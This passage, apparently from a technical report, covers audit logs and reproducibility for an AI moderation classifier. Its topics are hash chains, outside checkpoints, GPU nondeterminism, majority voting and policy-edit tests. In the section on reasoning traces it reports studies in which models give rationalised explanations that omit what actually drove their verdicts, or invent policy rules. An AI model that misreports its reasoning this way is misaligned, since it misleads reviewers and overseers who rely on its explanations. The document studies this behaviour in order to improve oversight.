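| 2 | Video of the dare, allowed, A2 | 9f3a | c04d |
| 3 | Doctor's warning, allowed, A1 | c04d | 71be |

The first record has no predecessor, so it takes a fixed starting value. The working log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word GENESIS for this value. Its verifier recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the position of the first mismatch.

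The verdict in record 2 was a mistake, because the video urges viewers to take part. Suppose a viewer is injured and an employee changes "allowed" to "violation". The altered record hashes to e882, but the stored hash is c04d, so the verifier reports a mismatch at record 2. If the employee replaces the stored hash as well, record 3 still holds c04d as its previous hash, so the verifier reports the mismatch there instead. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every later hash, which takes a computer a few seconds for a day's million records.

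A chain by itself therefore protects only against accidents and people who can't rewrite the whole log. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens AI agents' genome designs for biological risks, has this limit because the same administrators control the log and its verifier. It can also compute the chain with a secret key, which helps as long as the person with access to the log doesn't have the key. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable chatbot transcripts, describes an older scheme that changes the key as the log grows, so an intruder who takes over the machine can't alter entries from before the break-in without detection.

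Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without record 3. Negi and Beshane (2026), in *PerceptFence*, report this gap in their prototype, which filters what an AI assistant can see during screen sharing. Its verification function detects edited or reordered entries but accepts a log with its end missing, or even an empty log. At the video service, an employee could hide an afternoon's bad decisions by deleting every record since noon.

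The remedy is to have an outside party hold a checkpoint. Once an hour, the service sends that party the number of records so far and the latest hash, which in the example are 3 and 71be. If someone later shortens the log, it will have too few records, and if someone rewrites it, the hash at position 3 will be different. The outside party has to be independent of the service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) criticises Amazon's cloud logs because their integrity checks rely on Amazon, so a customer in a dispute with the company can't depend on them. A user who appeals a removal would have the same problem if the checks relied on the video service.

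*Mandato* (2026), which checks the actions of AI agents against signed mandates, adds timestamps from an outside authority to its checkpoints. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, timestamps and seals from a supervised ("qualified") provider carry a legal presumption of integrity. A timestamp proves that the hash existed at a certain time, but the service could still delete the signed checkpoint along with the records, so an auditor should keep a copy.

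Records newer than the last checkpoint remain unprotected. That is up to about 41,700 records with hourly checkpoints, or up to about 700 with a checkpoint every minute. For older records, the two arrangements compare as follows.

| What goes wrong | Chain that only the service holds | Count and latest hash also held outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a record | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits a record and recomputes all later hashes | Missed | Detected |
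| Someone deletes the end of the log | Missed | Detected |
| The software never logs a decision | Missed | Missed |
| The software logs a false entry | Missed | Missed |
| The classifier gives a wrong verdict | Missed | Missed |

*Mandato* claims an auditor can verify that its log is complete, but this verification can only cover entries that reached the log. To detect decisions that were never logged, the service has to compare the number of records with an independent count, such as the number of posts its upload system received.

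A chain is awkward for an outsider who wants to check a single record, because the verifier has to work through all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs. For the same three records, the steps are:

1. Hash each record on its own: *a = H(r₁)*, *b = H(r₂)*, *c = H(r₃)*.
2. Join the first two hashes and hash the result: *d = H(a ∥ b)*.
3. Carry *c* up unchanged, because it has no partner, and compute the root: *R = H(d ∥ c)*.

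The service gives the root to the outside party. If the broadcaster later wants proof that record 1 was in the log, the service provides record 1 with *b* and *c*. The broadcaster computes *a* from the record, *d* from *a* and *b*, and *R* from *d* and *c*, then compares the result with the root the outside party holds. The broadcaster learns only the hashes of the other two posts. With a million records the tree has 20 levels, so a proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses proofs of this kind.

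### Complete records of wrong verdicts

Record 2 would pass all of these checks even though its verdict is wrong, because a hash only detects changes made after the software wrote the record, not mistakes the classifier had already made.

A system can record its decisions completely and still get many of them wrong. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tested a system that packages each policy with a version number, the evidence it requires and the fields to log. They ran it with one fixed model, Gemma 4, on 600 tasks such as checking compliance and classifying risks. The version with audit checks produced every field needed to reconstruct a decision (audit completeness of 1.000), but its exact accuracy was 53.8%. A program that always answered "needs review" would have scored 45.3%, because that was the correct answer to 272 of the tasks.

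Without the audit checks, the same system had a completeness of 0.874 and an accuracy of 53.3%, so the checks filled the gaps in the records but left the decisions about as accurate as before. Citations were no better as a guide to accuracy. Every citation in the audited version referred to evidence the system had retrieved, but this was also true of a simple keyword search with an accuracy of 28.5%.

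The policies were short texts written for research, and a single expert chose the correct answers, so the 53.8% figure does not predict results for a moderation service. Completeness and accuracy can differ under any policy or answer key, however, because counting the recorded fields doesn't check whether the answers are correct. A service that reports "100% of decisions fully logged" should give its error rate alongside that figure.

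### Keeping the text or only its hash

The service must decide whether to record the posts themselves or only their hashes. Storing the posts takes little disk space. At 2 kilobytes each, a million records a day take up 2 gigabytes, or about 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on a single disk. This excludes the policy prompt, which the service stores once per release. Adding a 500-word reasoning trace to each record would take about 3 kilobytes more and bring the total to 1.8 terabytes a year.

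The reasons to store less are privacy and law. A log with full texts is a second copy of everything people have posted, including posts they have since deleted. Negi and Beshane keep only actions and hashes in their audit log, so a password that appears on a shared screen doesn't end up there. Tetteh and colleagues also store hashes by default, and store the full text only if the operator asks for it.

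Nobody can run the classifier again from a hash alone. A hash can only confirm that a copy from somewhere else matches the original, and such a copy may not exist. The broadcaster still has its clip, but the classifier read a transcript, and a new transcript that differs at all won't match the stored hash. This is less of a problem for Tetteh and colleagues, because the inputs to their tool are files that engineers keep anyway.

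Hashing also gives short texts limited privacy, because anyone with access to the log could hash a guess, such as "I tried it and passed out", and search for a match. *MemMark* (2026), a watermarking method for the long-term memory of AI agents, includes a random value called a nonce in each hash. If the service stores the nonces separately, a person who sees only the log cannot test guesses.

The nonce also helps with deletion requests. The service destroys the text and its nonce and keeps the hash, which can no longer be used to recover what the user wrote. This works only if the service computes the chain over the hash of the text, because deleting text that is itself part of the chain breaks the chain. *VCT* points out that ordinary secure logs cannot represent a legitimate deletion, so the service should add an entry with the number of the affected record, the reason and the name of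 the person who approved the deletion. The service may also have to delete the account number, since it can link the remaining data to a person. If the service stores the Merkle proof with each record, as *MemMark* does, the remaining records can still be checked one by one.

The service is not allowed to keep certain content, or can keep it only in a restricted store for the authorities. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. For such content, the ordinary log should hold the hash, the release, the verdict and the reference number of the report to the authorities, and staff must not copy the text into a test set.

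For everything else, the service could compromise by keeping the text of all posts for 30 days, which takes 60 gigabytes, and then deleting it unless the post led to a removal, an appeal or a human review. It should also keep a random 1% of all posts, because a store of mostly removed posts would be little help in studying what the classifier wrongly allows. That sample adds 10,000 records a day, or 7.3 gigabytes a year. The software should select posts for the sample as it classifies them, before anyone knows which decisions people will dispute.

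### The reasoning trace as evidence

A reviewer who reads gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning as the explanation of its verdict may be misled. OpenAI cautions that the reasoning traces can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret. The company put no direct training pressure on the traces and doesn't restrict their content. A trace for the broadcaster's clip might include a rule that news reports need a health warning, although version 7 has no such rule.

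Someone who compares the trace with the policy can spot an invented rule, but it is harder to notice when a trace leaves out what produced the verdict. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. A trace with a wrong calculation is still faithful if the model relied on that calculation.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether language models mention what influences their choices. Six models chose the better of two texts and gave a reason. The researchers attached false labels, such as dating one text 1950 and the other 2025, and then swapped them. On answers to factual questions, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the text with the newer date, but it never mentioned the date in its reasons. On creative writing,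 Claude 3 Haiku's choices moved by 71 points, again without any mention of the date. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in about half of their reasons on the factual questions, but their choices still moved by more than 30 points. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls such explanations rationalised, meaning they persuade a human reader but cite features that did not cause the decision.

These models were comparing texts, not applying a policy. Captions contain similar cues, though, such as the name of a well-known broadcaster.

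Models trained to reason at length seem to disclose what influenced their answers more often. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 of them 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to an answer. One was gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI made the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model. When a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledging it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the video service asks for a short explanation with the verdict, it should also store the reasoning channel, because the explanation is more likely to leave out something that influenced the verdict.

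A trace nearly always supports its verdict, even when the verdict is wrong, so checking that the two agree will catch few errors. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a program predicted a safety classifier's verdicts from its written reasons alone, with the words for the label masked. The predictions matched the classifier's verdicts more than 97% of the time, and matches counted even when the classifier was wrong. In *GuardianBench* (2026), a test of models that judge instructions to robots, 86.1% to 98.5% of wrong verdicts, depending on the model, agreed with the model's own description of the risk.

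*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined a language model that played poker by a stated rule. In about a third of its errors, the model gave plausible numbers and the correct rule, then gave a decision that did not follow from them. A contradiction between a classifier's reasoning trace and its verdict is therefore a good reason to send the post to a reviewer, but agreement between them is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

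People who reviewed a model's reasoning in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented statements, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict. For these reasons, reviewer 17 decided on the clip before seeing the model's answer, and the record includes that fact.

Traces are more useful for finding faults in the classifier as a whole. Kazemi Rad and colleagues grade them from 1 to 5 on how faithfully they apply the policy. A trace gets a 1 if it uses a rule not in the policy or ignores one that clearly is, and a 5 if it uses only rules that the policy states or clearly implies. They also grade whether the conclusion follows from the earlier steps, and give the lowest mark if it could be reversed without changing any of them. If the service grades a random sample after each release, a rise in the lowest marks is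 an early sign that the model is using rules from outside the policy.

The service can also require statements that software can check. *VARM-Bench* (2026), a test of moderation for abusive speech in Chinese, has models state six facts in a fixed form, such as the target of the abuse and the author's stance, because a model can choose the right label but misidentify the target. Under version 8, the video service could ask the model to quote the exact words in the transcript that a viewer could copy. A few lines of code can then check that the transcript contains those words. This catches invented quotes but doesn't show the computation inside the model.

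### What a cited rule number supports

When a word list blocks a post, the matched word is the cause, and the post would go through if someone deleted that word from the list. But the "A2" in the clip's record is text that the model generated along with the verdict, so the model might have allowed the clip even if the policy had contained no rule A2.

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the rule they are given, using regulations and platform policies from 20 fields. They gave five models a case and the rule that governs it, then deleted the rule. On average, the verdict changed in 5.3% of cases. Replacing the rule with one from a different field changed 8.2% of verdicts, and turning "must" into "must not" changed 7.0%. The four general-purpose models were right in 90% to 92% of cases with the rule in place, and deleting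 it changed their accuracy by no more than four points.

The result doesn't show that models ignore rules, because many of the cases were easy to judge from the facts alone. The prompts also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so some models may never have received the decisive clause. In cases where deleting the rule turned a right verdict into a wrong one, swapping the rule changed 73% to 100% of the verdicts. But in an ordinary case, a correct verdict is poor evidence that the model used the rule. A model may well judge a report about two pupils in hospital to be harmless whether or not the policy has an exception for news.

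Asking for a quotation doesn't solve the problem. Sadhu and colleagues also had the models quote the most relevant clause before answering, this time with the full rule in the prompt. No model improved significantly on the cases where verdicts had depended least on the rule, and one model's accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

A single rule number can also be incomplete. The training examples for *SingGuard* give the first rule a post breaks, and the video service's answer format allows only one. A video that urges viewers to take part (V1) and lists the amounts (V2) may appear in the log under V1 alone. A policy team that counts V2 records to find out how often people post instructions will then undercount them.

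The rule number is still worth storing. Software can check that the rule exists in the release and fits the verdict, which catches obvious errors such as a "violation" verdict that cites A2. The service can tell the broadcaster which rule the classifier cited, and a reviewer can judge whether that rule covers the clip under version 7. These uses are valid even if the cited rule didn't cause the verdict, but the decision record alone can't show that the classifier allowed the clip because of A2.

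## Reproducing a past decision

Someone who asks the video service to reproduce a decision may want either a historical replay or a re-execution. A historical replay uses stored records to reconstruct what the service decided and under which version of the policy. A re-execution runs the classifier again on the stored input to see whether it gives the same verdict. The two can differ when the classifier reads a written policy. They always agree when the rule is fixed, so engineers who work with ordinary code rarely need separate terms.

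### What replay and re-execution can settle

The parent who complains in March 2027 about the broadcaster's clip could be asking any of four questions. The answers continue the invented example.

| Question | How to answer it | Answer for the clip |
|---|---|---|
| What did the service decide, and under which rules? | Historical replay | Allowed under A2; release DC-146, policy version 7 |
| Was that the classifier's usual verdict or a fluke? | Re-execution under DC-146 | 19 of 20 new runs return "allowed" |
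| Would the service allow the clip today? | A run under the current release | No, violation of V2 |
| Was the verdict right? | A person's judgment under version 7 | Yes, reviewer 17 also allowed it |

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that approves or blocks the actions of AI agents and keeps old rules separate from current ones. Historical replay ties an old request to the hash of the old policy, while live evaluation uses the policy now in force. Without this separation, the system's accuracy on synthetic test cases fell from 98.9% to 91.6%, and it wrongly allowed 6.7% of them.

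VeriWeave can also recompute an old decision exactly, because it decides without a language model. The same request, evidence and policy version always give the same result. But this fixed rule agreed with human annotators less often than a language model did. On 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law, VeriWeave matched the annotators 80.0% of the time, against 97.3% for Gemma 4 31B. In all 30 of its errors, VeriWeave sent a case to human review when the annotators would have allowed it. The video service needs a language model for its judgments, so it must reproduce past decisions another way.

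*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes how to reproduce a past run of software that calls language models. Nakajima's system, ActiveGraph, stores each model response under a hash of the complete request. During a replay, it returns the stored response instead of calling the model again. Nakajima claims determinism only for replaying the log, since running the same agent again may well produce a different result.

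ActiveGraph also has a strict mode, which reruns the code around the model and stops at the first event that differs from the log. The video service could do the same for the clip by feeding the two stored outputs through October's answer parser and action rules, then checking that they lead to "published without restriction". A mismatch would point to a fault in the code or the record. A match would show that the service handled the model's answer correctly, but not that the model would give that answer again. In its default, permissive mode, ActiveGraph calls the model whenever a request no longer matches a stored one. This is convenient for developers, but it could mix new verdicts with old ones in an investigation.

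### Why temperature zero still leaves room for change

A language model gives every possible next token a score. At temperature 0, the server always picks the token with the highest score, which removes deliberate randomness. The scores can still vary slightly because computers round the result of every addition to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for the token "1" (violation) is the sum of 10.0, 0.04, 0.04 and −9.00. The exact total is 1.08.

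- One after another: 10.0 + 0.04 is 10.04, which rounds to 10.0. Adding the second 0.04 gives 10.0 again. Subtracting 9.00 leaves 1.00.
- In pairs: 10.0 + 0.04 again rounds to 10.0, but 0.04 − 9.00 is −8.96, with nothing to round. The two partial sums add up to 1.04.

If the token "0" (allowed) scores 1.02 either way, the first order gives "allowed" and the second gives "violation".

The order in which the numbers are added depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests the server processes together. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four terms. When there is only one request, the graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum between two units to keep both busy, so it adds the terms in pairs. When there are four requests, each unit takes whole requests and adds each one's terms one after another. A post's score can therefore depend on how many other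 people are uploading at the same time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the main cause is varying server load, rather than the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel units finish, which many engineers blame. The operations a model needs to produce text give identical bits every time if the batch is the same, but the batch changes with the load on the server, which users can't see or control.

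The differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 of a small model's token choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed in 62 of them (0.19%), all among the 1,405 choices where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts alone a second time changed none of the choices.

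One changed token can change the rest of the text, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". The lab then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

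### When a different text means a different verdict

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, and a reader looking only for the city would not notice the change. A classifier's reasoning can likewise vary and still lead to the same label. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured how much of this variation affects the result. Rane gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, then repeated the test after restarting the server and after changing the order of the questions.

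| What differs between two runs | After a restart | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the text | 24.56% | 29.00% |
| The answer extracted from it | 3.01% | 3.57% |
| Whether the answer is right | 1.38% | 1.72% |

If a classifier returns only "violation" or "allowed", any change in its answer also changes whether the answer is right, so the last two rows would be the same. The table can't be used to predict rates for the video service, whose task is different, but it shows why comparing texts is a poor test of repeatability. A team that compared texts would report a problem with a quarter of its decisions, when the share of results that changed is closer to one in seventy.

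Longer outputs have more jitter, because each token is another chance for a near-tie. Excluding runs at lower precision, the server configurations Rane tested changed the result on 4.5% to 6.5% of the long mathematical derivations, but on at most 0.41% of the multiple-choice questions. A classifier that returns only a label should therefore be steadier than one that first writes 200 words of reasoning, but it gives the reviewer no reasoning to read.

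Hosted models that judge which of two answers is better also change their verdicts at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 pairs. On the other ten pairs, any two runs disagreed 32.2% of the time on average, close to what you would see if eight runs gave one verdict and two gave the other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut disagreement from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Setting the temperature to zero is clearly worth doing, but an operator can't assume that it removes the variation. Safety judges also vary between runs, and any test of a reworded policy has to subtract that variation.

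Measuring jitter from a single pair of runs is unreliable. Rane compared three restarts in pairs, and the two runs in a pair differed on 25 to 62 questions, depending on the pair. When he compared one of the restarts with the other two, his automatic check rejected it as a changed system, although nothing had changed. He recommends at least three repeat runs, including some with the requests in a different order, since live traffic never arrives in the same order twice.

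### Making the classifier repeatable

Engineers can now remove the dependence on load in several ways. The most common is to switch on batch-invariant kernels, which the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both offer. With vLLM's version, Rane found no difference in any of the 3,380 texts after restarts or reordering.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast kernels and checks their output. The server generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks so that the check always does its additions in the same order. If a token differs, the server discards the text from that point and continues from the last token that matched. More than half of the requests need no correction. Only requests marked as needing a repeatable answer are checked, so the amount of extra computation depends on how many there are.

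A third approach, CoRun by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt separately, then generates text in a batch that always has 256 places, filling empty ones with dummy entries. On three large models, its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. However, CoRun needs enough traffic to be faster. With only one real request, it was slower once the batch had more than 64 places.

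A simpler option is to calculate with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens in 32,640 choices at 32-bit precision. The higher precision makes near-ties much rarer, but the order of addition can still vary, so identical output isn't guaranteed.

Published figures for how much batch-invariant kernels slow inference are hard to reconcile. The highest come from Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*. The last column converts each result into a rough multiple of the normal time.

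| Measured by | Setting | Result | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rane | 4-billion-parameter model, one consumer GPU | About 4% slower | 1.04 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short texts | 1.6 |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 requests at once, one of which must be repeatable | 415 tokens a second instead of 931 | 2.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three large models | Throughput down by as much as 74% | Up to 3.8 |
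| Xin and colleagues | Models of 30 and 70 billion parameters on four data-centre GPUs | Time per token | 1.6 to 10.3 |

Part of the spread comes from the hardware. When a model runs on several GPUs, they must add up their partial results many times, and the repeatable way of doing this is slow. Rane's model fitted on one GPU, so it avoided that step. Software also matters. Thinking Machines Lab needed 55 seconds before it improved one kernel, and Rane used a later release of vLLM than Zhao or Xin and their colleagues. Gond and colleagues deliberately chose an unfavourable case, in which one request slows down ten others that don't need repeatable answers.

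According to Xin and colleagues, the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang are slow because they use one conservative kernel for each operation, even though many of the fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Outputs vary when the server switches between kernels according to batch size. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values that govern the choice between them, and it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. Most of the published slowdown therefore seems to come from how engineers have built these modes, and it will probably keep shrinking. However, Detent has to be tuned to the traffic, and a job can take 4.17 times as long if the values were tuned for a different kind. The video service would also have to add these values to its release manifest, since changing them can change the output.

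The vLLM and SGLang modes that promise identical output do not deliver it for every model, so operators should not rely on a mode's name. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested each mode with two implementations of the attention operation. They defined a system as deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state for its random choices give bit-for-bit identical scores at every position, whatever else the server is doing. Three of the four combinations matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced some mismatches with Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch in the scores may not change any token, and even a changed token may not change the verdict.

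The video service should therefore test its own classifier by running the same posts alone, in full batches and in shuffled order. The posts should vary in length, because a test at a single length can miss the effect of batching. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's scores never depended on the batch when texts were 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens, with a batch of 8 or 16, the batch affected more than half of the token choices.

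Batch-invariant kernels also don't prevent differences caused by a change in numerical precision. To save memory, many servers store the intermediate results for text they have already read, known as the KV cache, in 8 bits per number instead of 16. When Rane did this with batch-invariant kernels on, 3.91% of the graded results changed, although accuracy moved by only half a point. Short answers were affected too. With ordinary kernels, the 8-bit cache raised the rate of changed results on multiple-choice questions from at most 0.41% to 2.63%. The 8-bit version is a different configuration rather than a source of jitter, so re-running an October verdict with a cache setting introduced in January tests a different classifier. The 8-bit version should therefore have its own release identifier.

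A repeatable mode helps reproduce a past verdict only if it was on when the service made the decision. If the service judged the clip with ordinary kernels and an investigator later switches on batch-invariant ones, the investigator will get the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer the classifier gave in October. The selective method of Gond and colleagues has the same problem, because nobody knows at upload which verdicts people will dispute. The service could mark posts it already treats with extra care, such as those from news outlets, for repeatable processing.

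Repeatability is also the least demanding of the five properties of a fixed rule. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition and still produce the wrong output. If two labels score almost equally for a post, a deterministic classifier returns the same one every time, but an extra comma in the policy could still change the result.

### What a majority vote buys

An operator who can't make the classifier repeatable can run it several times and take the most common verdict. Suppose a post gets "violation" in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent. Two runs disagree when one says "violation" and the other "allowed", which can happen in two ways:

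2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%

A majority of five says "violation" if at least three runs do:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991, or 99.1%

The benefit shrinks quickly as the post gets closer to a tie.

| Share of runs that say "violation" | Two single runs disagree | Majority of five says "violation" | Two majorities of five disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.0% | 99.1% | 1.7% |
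| 75% | 37.5% | 89.6% | 18.6% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 68.3% | 43.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If 10,000 of the service's million daily posts got one verdict in 90% of runs and the other in 10%, and the verdicts on the rest never changed, running the classifier once per post would give about 1,000 posts a day their less common verdict. Taking the majority verdict of five runs would reduce that to about 86, but the classifier would run five million times a day instead of one million. At Zentropi's list prices, that would raise the daily bill from $8 to $40 with Zentropi's own small model, or from $2,000 to $10,000 with GPT-5.4. Stopping as soon as three runs agree gives the same verdicts and takes, on average, little more than three runs per post.

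The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which may not be true at temperature 0. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the variation as a small set of arithmetic paths, one for each way the server can order its additions. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave them exactly the same results, which suggests that all three sizes followed the same path. Five runs sent one after another when the server has little traffic could also follow the same path, in which case their agreement would add no information beyond the first run. With batch-invariant kernels at temperature 0, a vote is pointless because every run gives the same result. Raising the temperature makes the runs independent, but it also makes the results vary more, and the vote then has to offset some of that added variation.

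The service should store all the votes, because a log that contains only the majority verdict hides how close the vote was. A three-to-two split gets the same entry as a unanimous vote, so the most doubtful posts look as settled as the rest. Voting also hides mistakes, because it reinforces whatever verdict the classifier usually gives. If "violation" is the wrong verdict for the post in the example, a single run is right one time in ten, but the majority of five is right less than one time in a hundred.

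### A procedure for a contested verdict

When someone disputes a verdict, the service can proceed in four steps.

1. Replay the decision. Staff find the record, check it against the checkpoint held outside the service, and establish which release and policy version applied. They then put the stored output through that release's parser and action rules. If the model answered "allowed" and the software removed the post anyway, they have found the fault and need no further runs.
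2. Re-execute the classifier 20 times under the complete original release, on the stored input. They spread the runs over busy and quiet hours and store every output.
3. Report the split alongside the recorded verdict, for example "recorded as violation; 12 of 20 new runs say violation". A single new run would have produced a confident "confirmed" or "overturned" that was little better than the toss of a coin.
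4. Send the post to a person if fewer than 18 of the 20 runs agree, or if most of them contradict the record. The reviewer applies the policy version that was in force at the time, without seeing the split first.

The threshold of 18 matching verdicts is a choice. A post whose verdicts tend to split 60 to 40 has only a 0.4% chance of reaching it, while one that tends to split 90 to 10 falls short and goes to a person about a third of the time. Fewer runs would leave more doubt, since ten runs on a post with a 90 to 10 split would give identical verdicts 35% of the time.

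The service already sends every user's appeal to a person, and it should keep doing so even when all 20 runs agree, because they can agree on a wrong verdict. The last step matters most for disputes that no person would otherwise review, such as a complaint about somebody else's post or a question from an auditor. In an appeal, if all 20 runs return "violation" and the reviewer disagrees, the classifier is probably making the same mistake on similar posts, and staff should look for them. If the split is 12 to 8, the rule may be unclear, and the post is a good candidate for the gold set.

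If a classifier returns only a label or a score, the service can spot near-ties with less work by storing the gap between the top two scores, or the distance from the cutoff, with each verdict. This works less well when the model reasons first, because the reasoning has usually settled the label before the model writes it, and the near-tie may be a hundred tokens earlier. In Rane's data, small gaps across the whole output predicted which results would change, but output length predicted this almost as well.

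### After the snapshot has gone

Re-executing a past decision exactly requires more than the old weights. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only when the hardware, software, numerical format and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. A service that keeps the gpt-oss-safeguard weights but replaces its GPUs in 2027 can still run the October release repeatedly and see how often it reaches each verdict, but it can no longer expect identical text. A hosted model can't be re-run at all once the provider shuts down the snapshot.

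Historical replay still works without the old model because it uses only stored data. Staff can show what the classifier read and returned, verify the hashes, and rerun the parser and the action rules. A person can still judge the post under version 7 of the policy. Staff can also give the post and version 7 to a current model, which may help a reviewer, but they have to label the result as a new opinion from a different classifier. A disagreement between that result and the record is not evidence that the old model made an unusual choice.

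Once the old model is shut down, the service can no longer measure how consistently that model would have repeated a verdict. Before the shutdown date, the service should therefore rerun the model several times on every post with an open dispute and record how many runs gave each verdict. It should do the same for a random sample of posts, to estimate how much the old model's verdicts vary between runs for disputes that have yet to arise. Ten runs on each of the 10,000 posts that the service keeps from a single day come to 100,000 checks, which would cost 80 cents with Zentropi's small model or $200 with GPT-5.4.

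## Testing whether the classifier follows a change in the policy

Version 8 should change the verdict on the broadcaster's clip from "allowed" to "violation". Even if the video service edits the prompt, records the release and logs every decision correctly, the classifier may still answer "allowed". A language model learns about harmful content in training, and to the extent that its verdict comes from that training, editing a clause won't change it. A fixed rule cannot fail in this way because its result depends only on the rule and the input.

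An ordinary accuracy test would not detect a classifier that ignored the policy edit. The classifier would misjudge 300 of the day's million posts, which lowers accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. Even among the 2,000 news reports, it would be right about the 1,700 whose correct verdict is the same under both versions of the policy. The service needs test items whose correct verdict the edit changes.

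### Removing the clause that decides the verdict

The most direct test is to keep the item the same, change only the policy clause that decides its verdict, and check whether the classifier's verdict changes too. Sadhu and colleagues came close to this by deleting the rule that governed a case. But they gave the models only that one rule, so after the deletion the prompt no longer determined a correct verdict.

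In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) removed only the rules that a conversation broke. The remaining policy allows the conversation, so the correct verdict becomes "safe". They tested DynaGuard-8B, which is trained to judge conversations against user-supplied rules, and two versions of Qwen3-4B, a general model. The F1 scores match those they report for a modified form of DynaBench, a test set with an average of 13.8 rules per conversation and a maximum of 91.

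| Model | F1, full policy | F1, no policy | Verdict turned to "safe" after removal of the broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | Below 6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 55.1% | Below 6% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | Below 6% | 36% |

The specialised model did worst, although it had the highest F1 under the full policy. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training has weakened an ability that general models keep. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because DynaGuard-8B is twice the size of the other two models and they tested no model of that size without the specialised training. They also didn't remove a rule that the conversation did not break as a control, so some verdicts may have changed because they were borderline and any edit would have changed them.

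It is also unclear which conversations the percentages cover. If they include conversations that a model never flagged, a program that always answered "safe" would score 100%. This matters most for Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy (63.05%) and F1 on the modified DynaBench imply that it correctly flagged only about 7% of all conversations.

Li and colleagues explain the failure by the position of the rules and by general notions of harm that the models learned in training. The second explanation only partly fits their data. All three models defaulted to "safe" when the whole policy was missing, so the content alone was evidently not enough to produce a flag. Zhang and colleagues point out that many DynaBench rules cover matters such as never using emojis, where a general sense of harm offers little guidance. DynaGuard may have learned to predict a violation whenever it is given a list of rules, or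 it may have matched the conversation to a neighbouring rule, but the test reveals the failure whatever the cause.

The video service can run a better-controlled version of the test. It takes 200 posts that the classifier flags and that reviewers agree break only V2, then runs the classifier on them with three different prompts. The results here are invented.

| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that turn to "allowed" |
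|---|---|
| None | 4 of 200 |
| Remove V1, which these posts don't break | 20 of 200 |
| Remove V2 | 150 of 200 |

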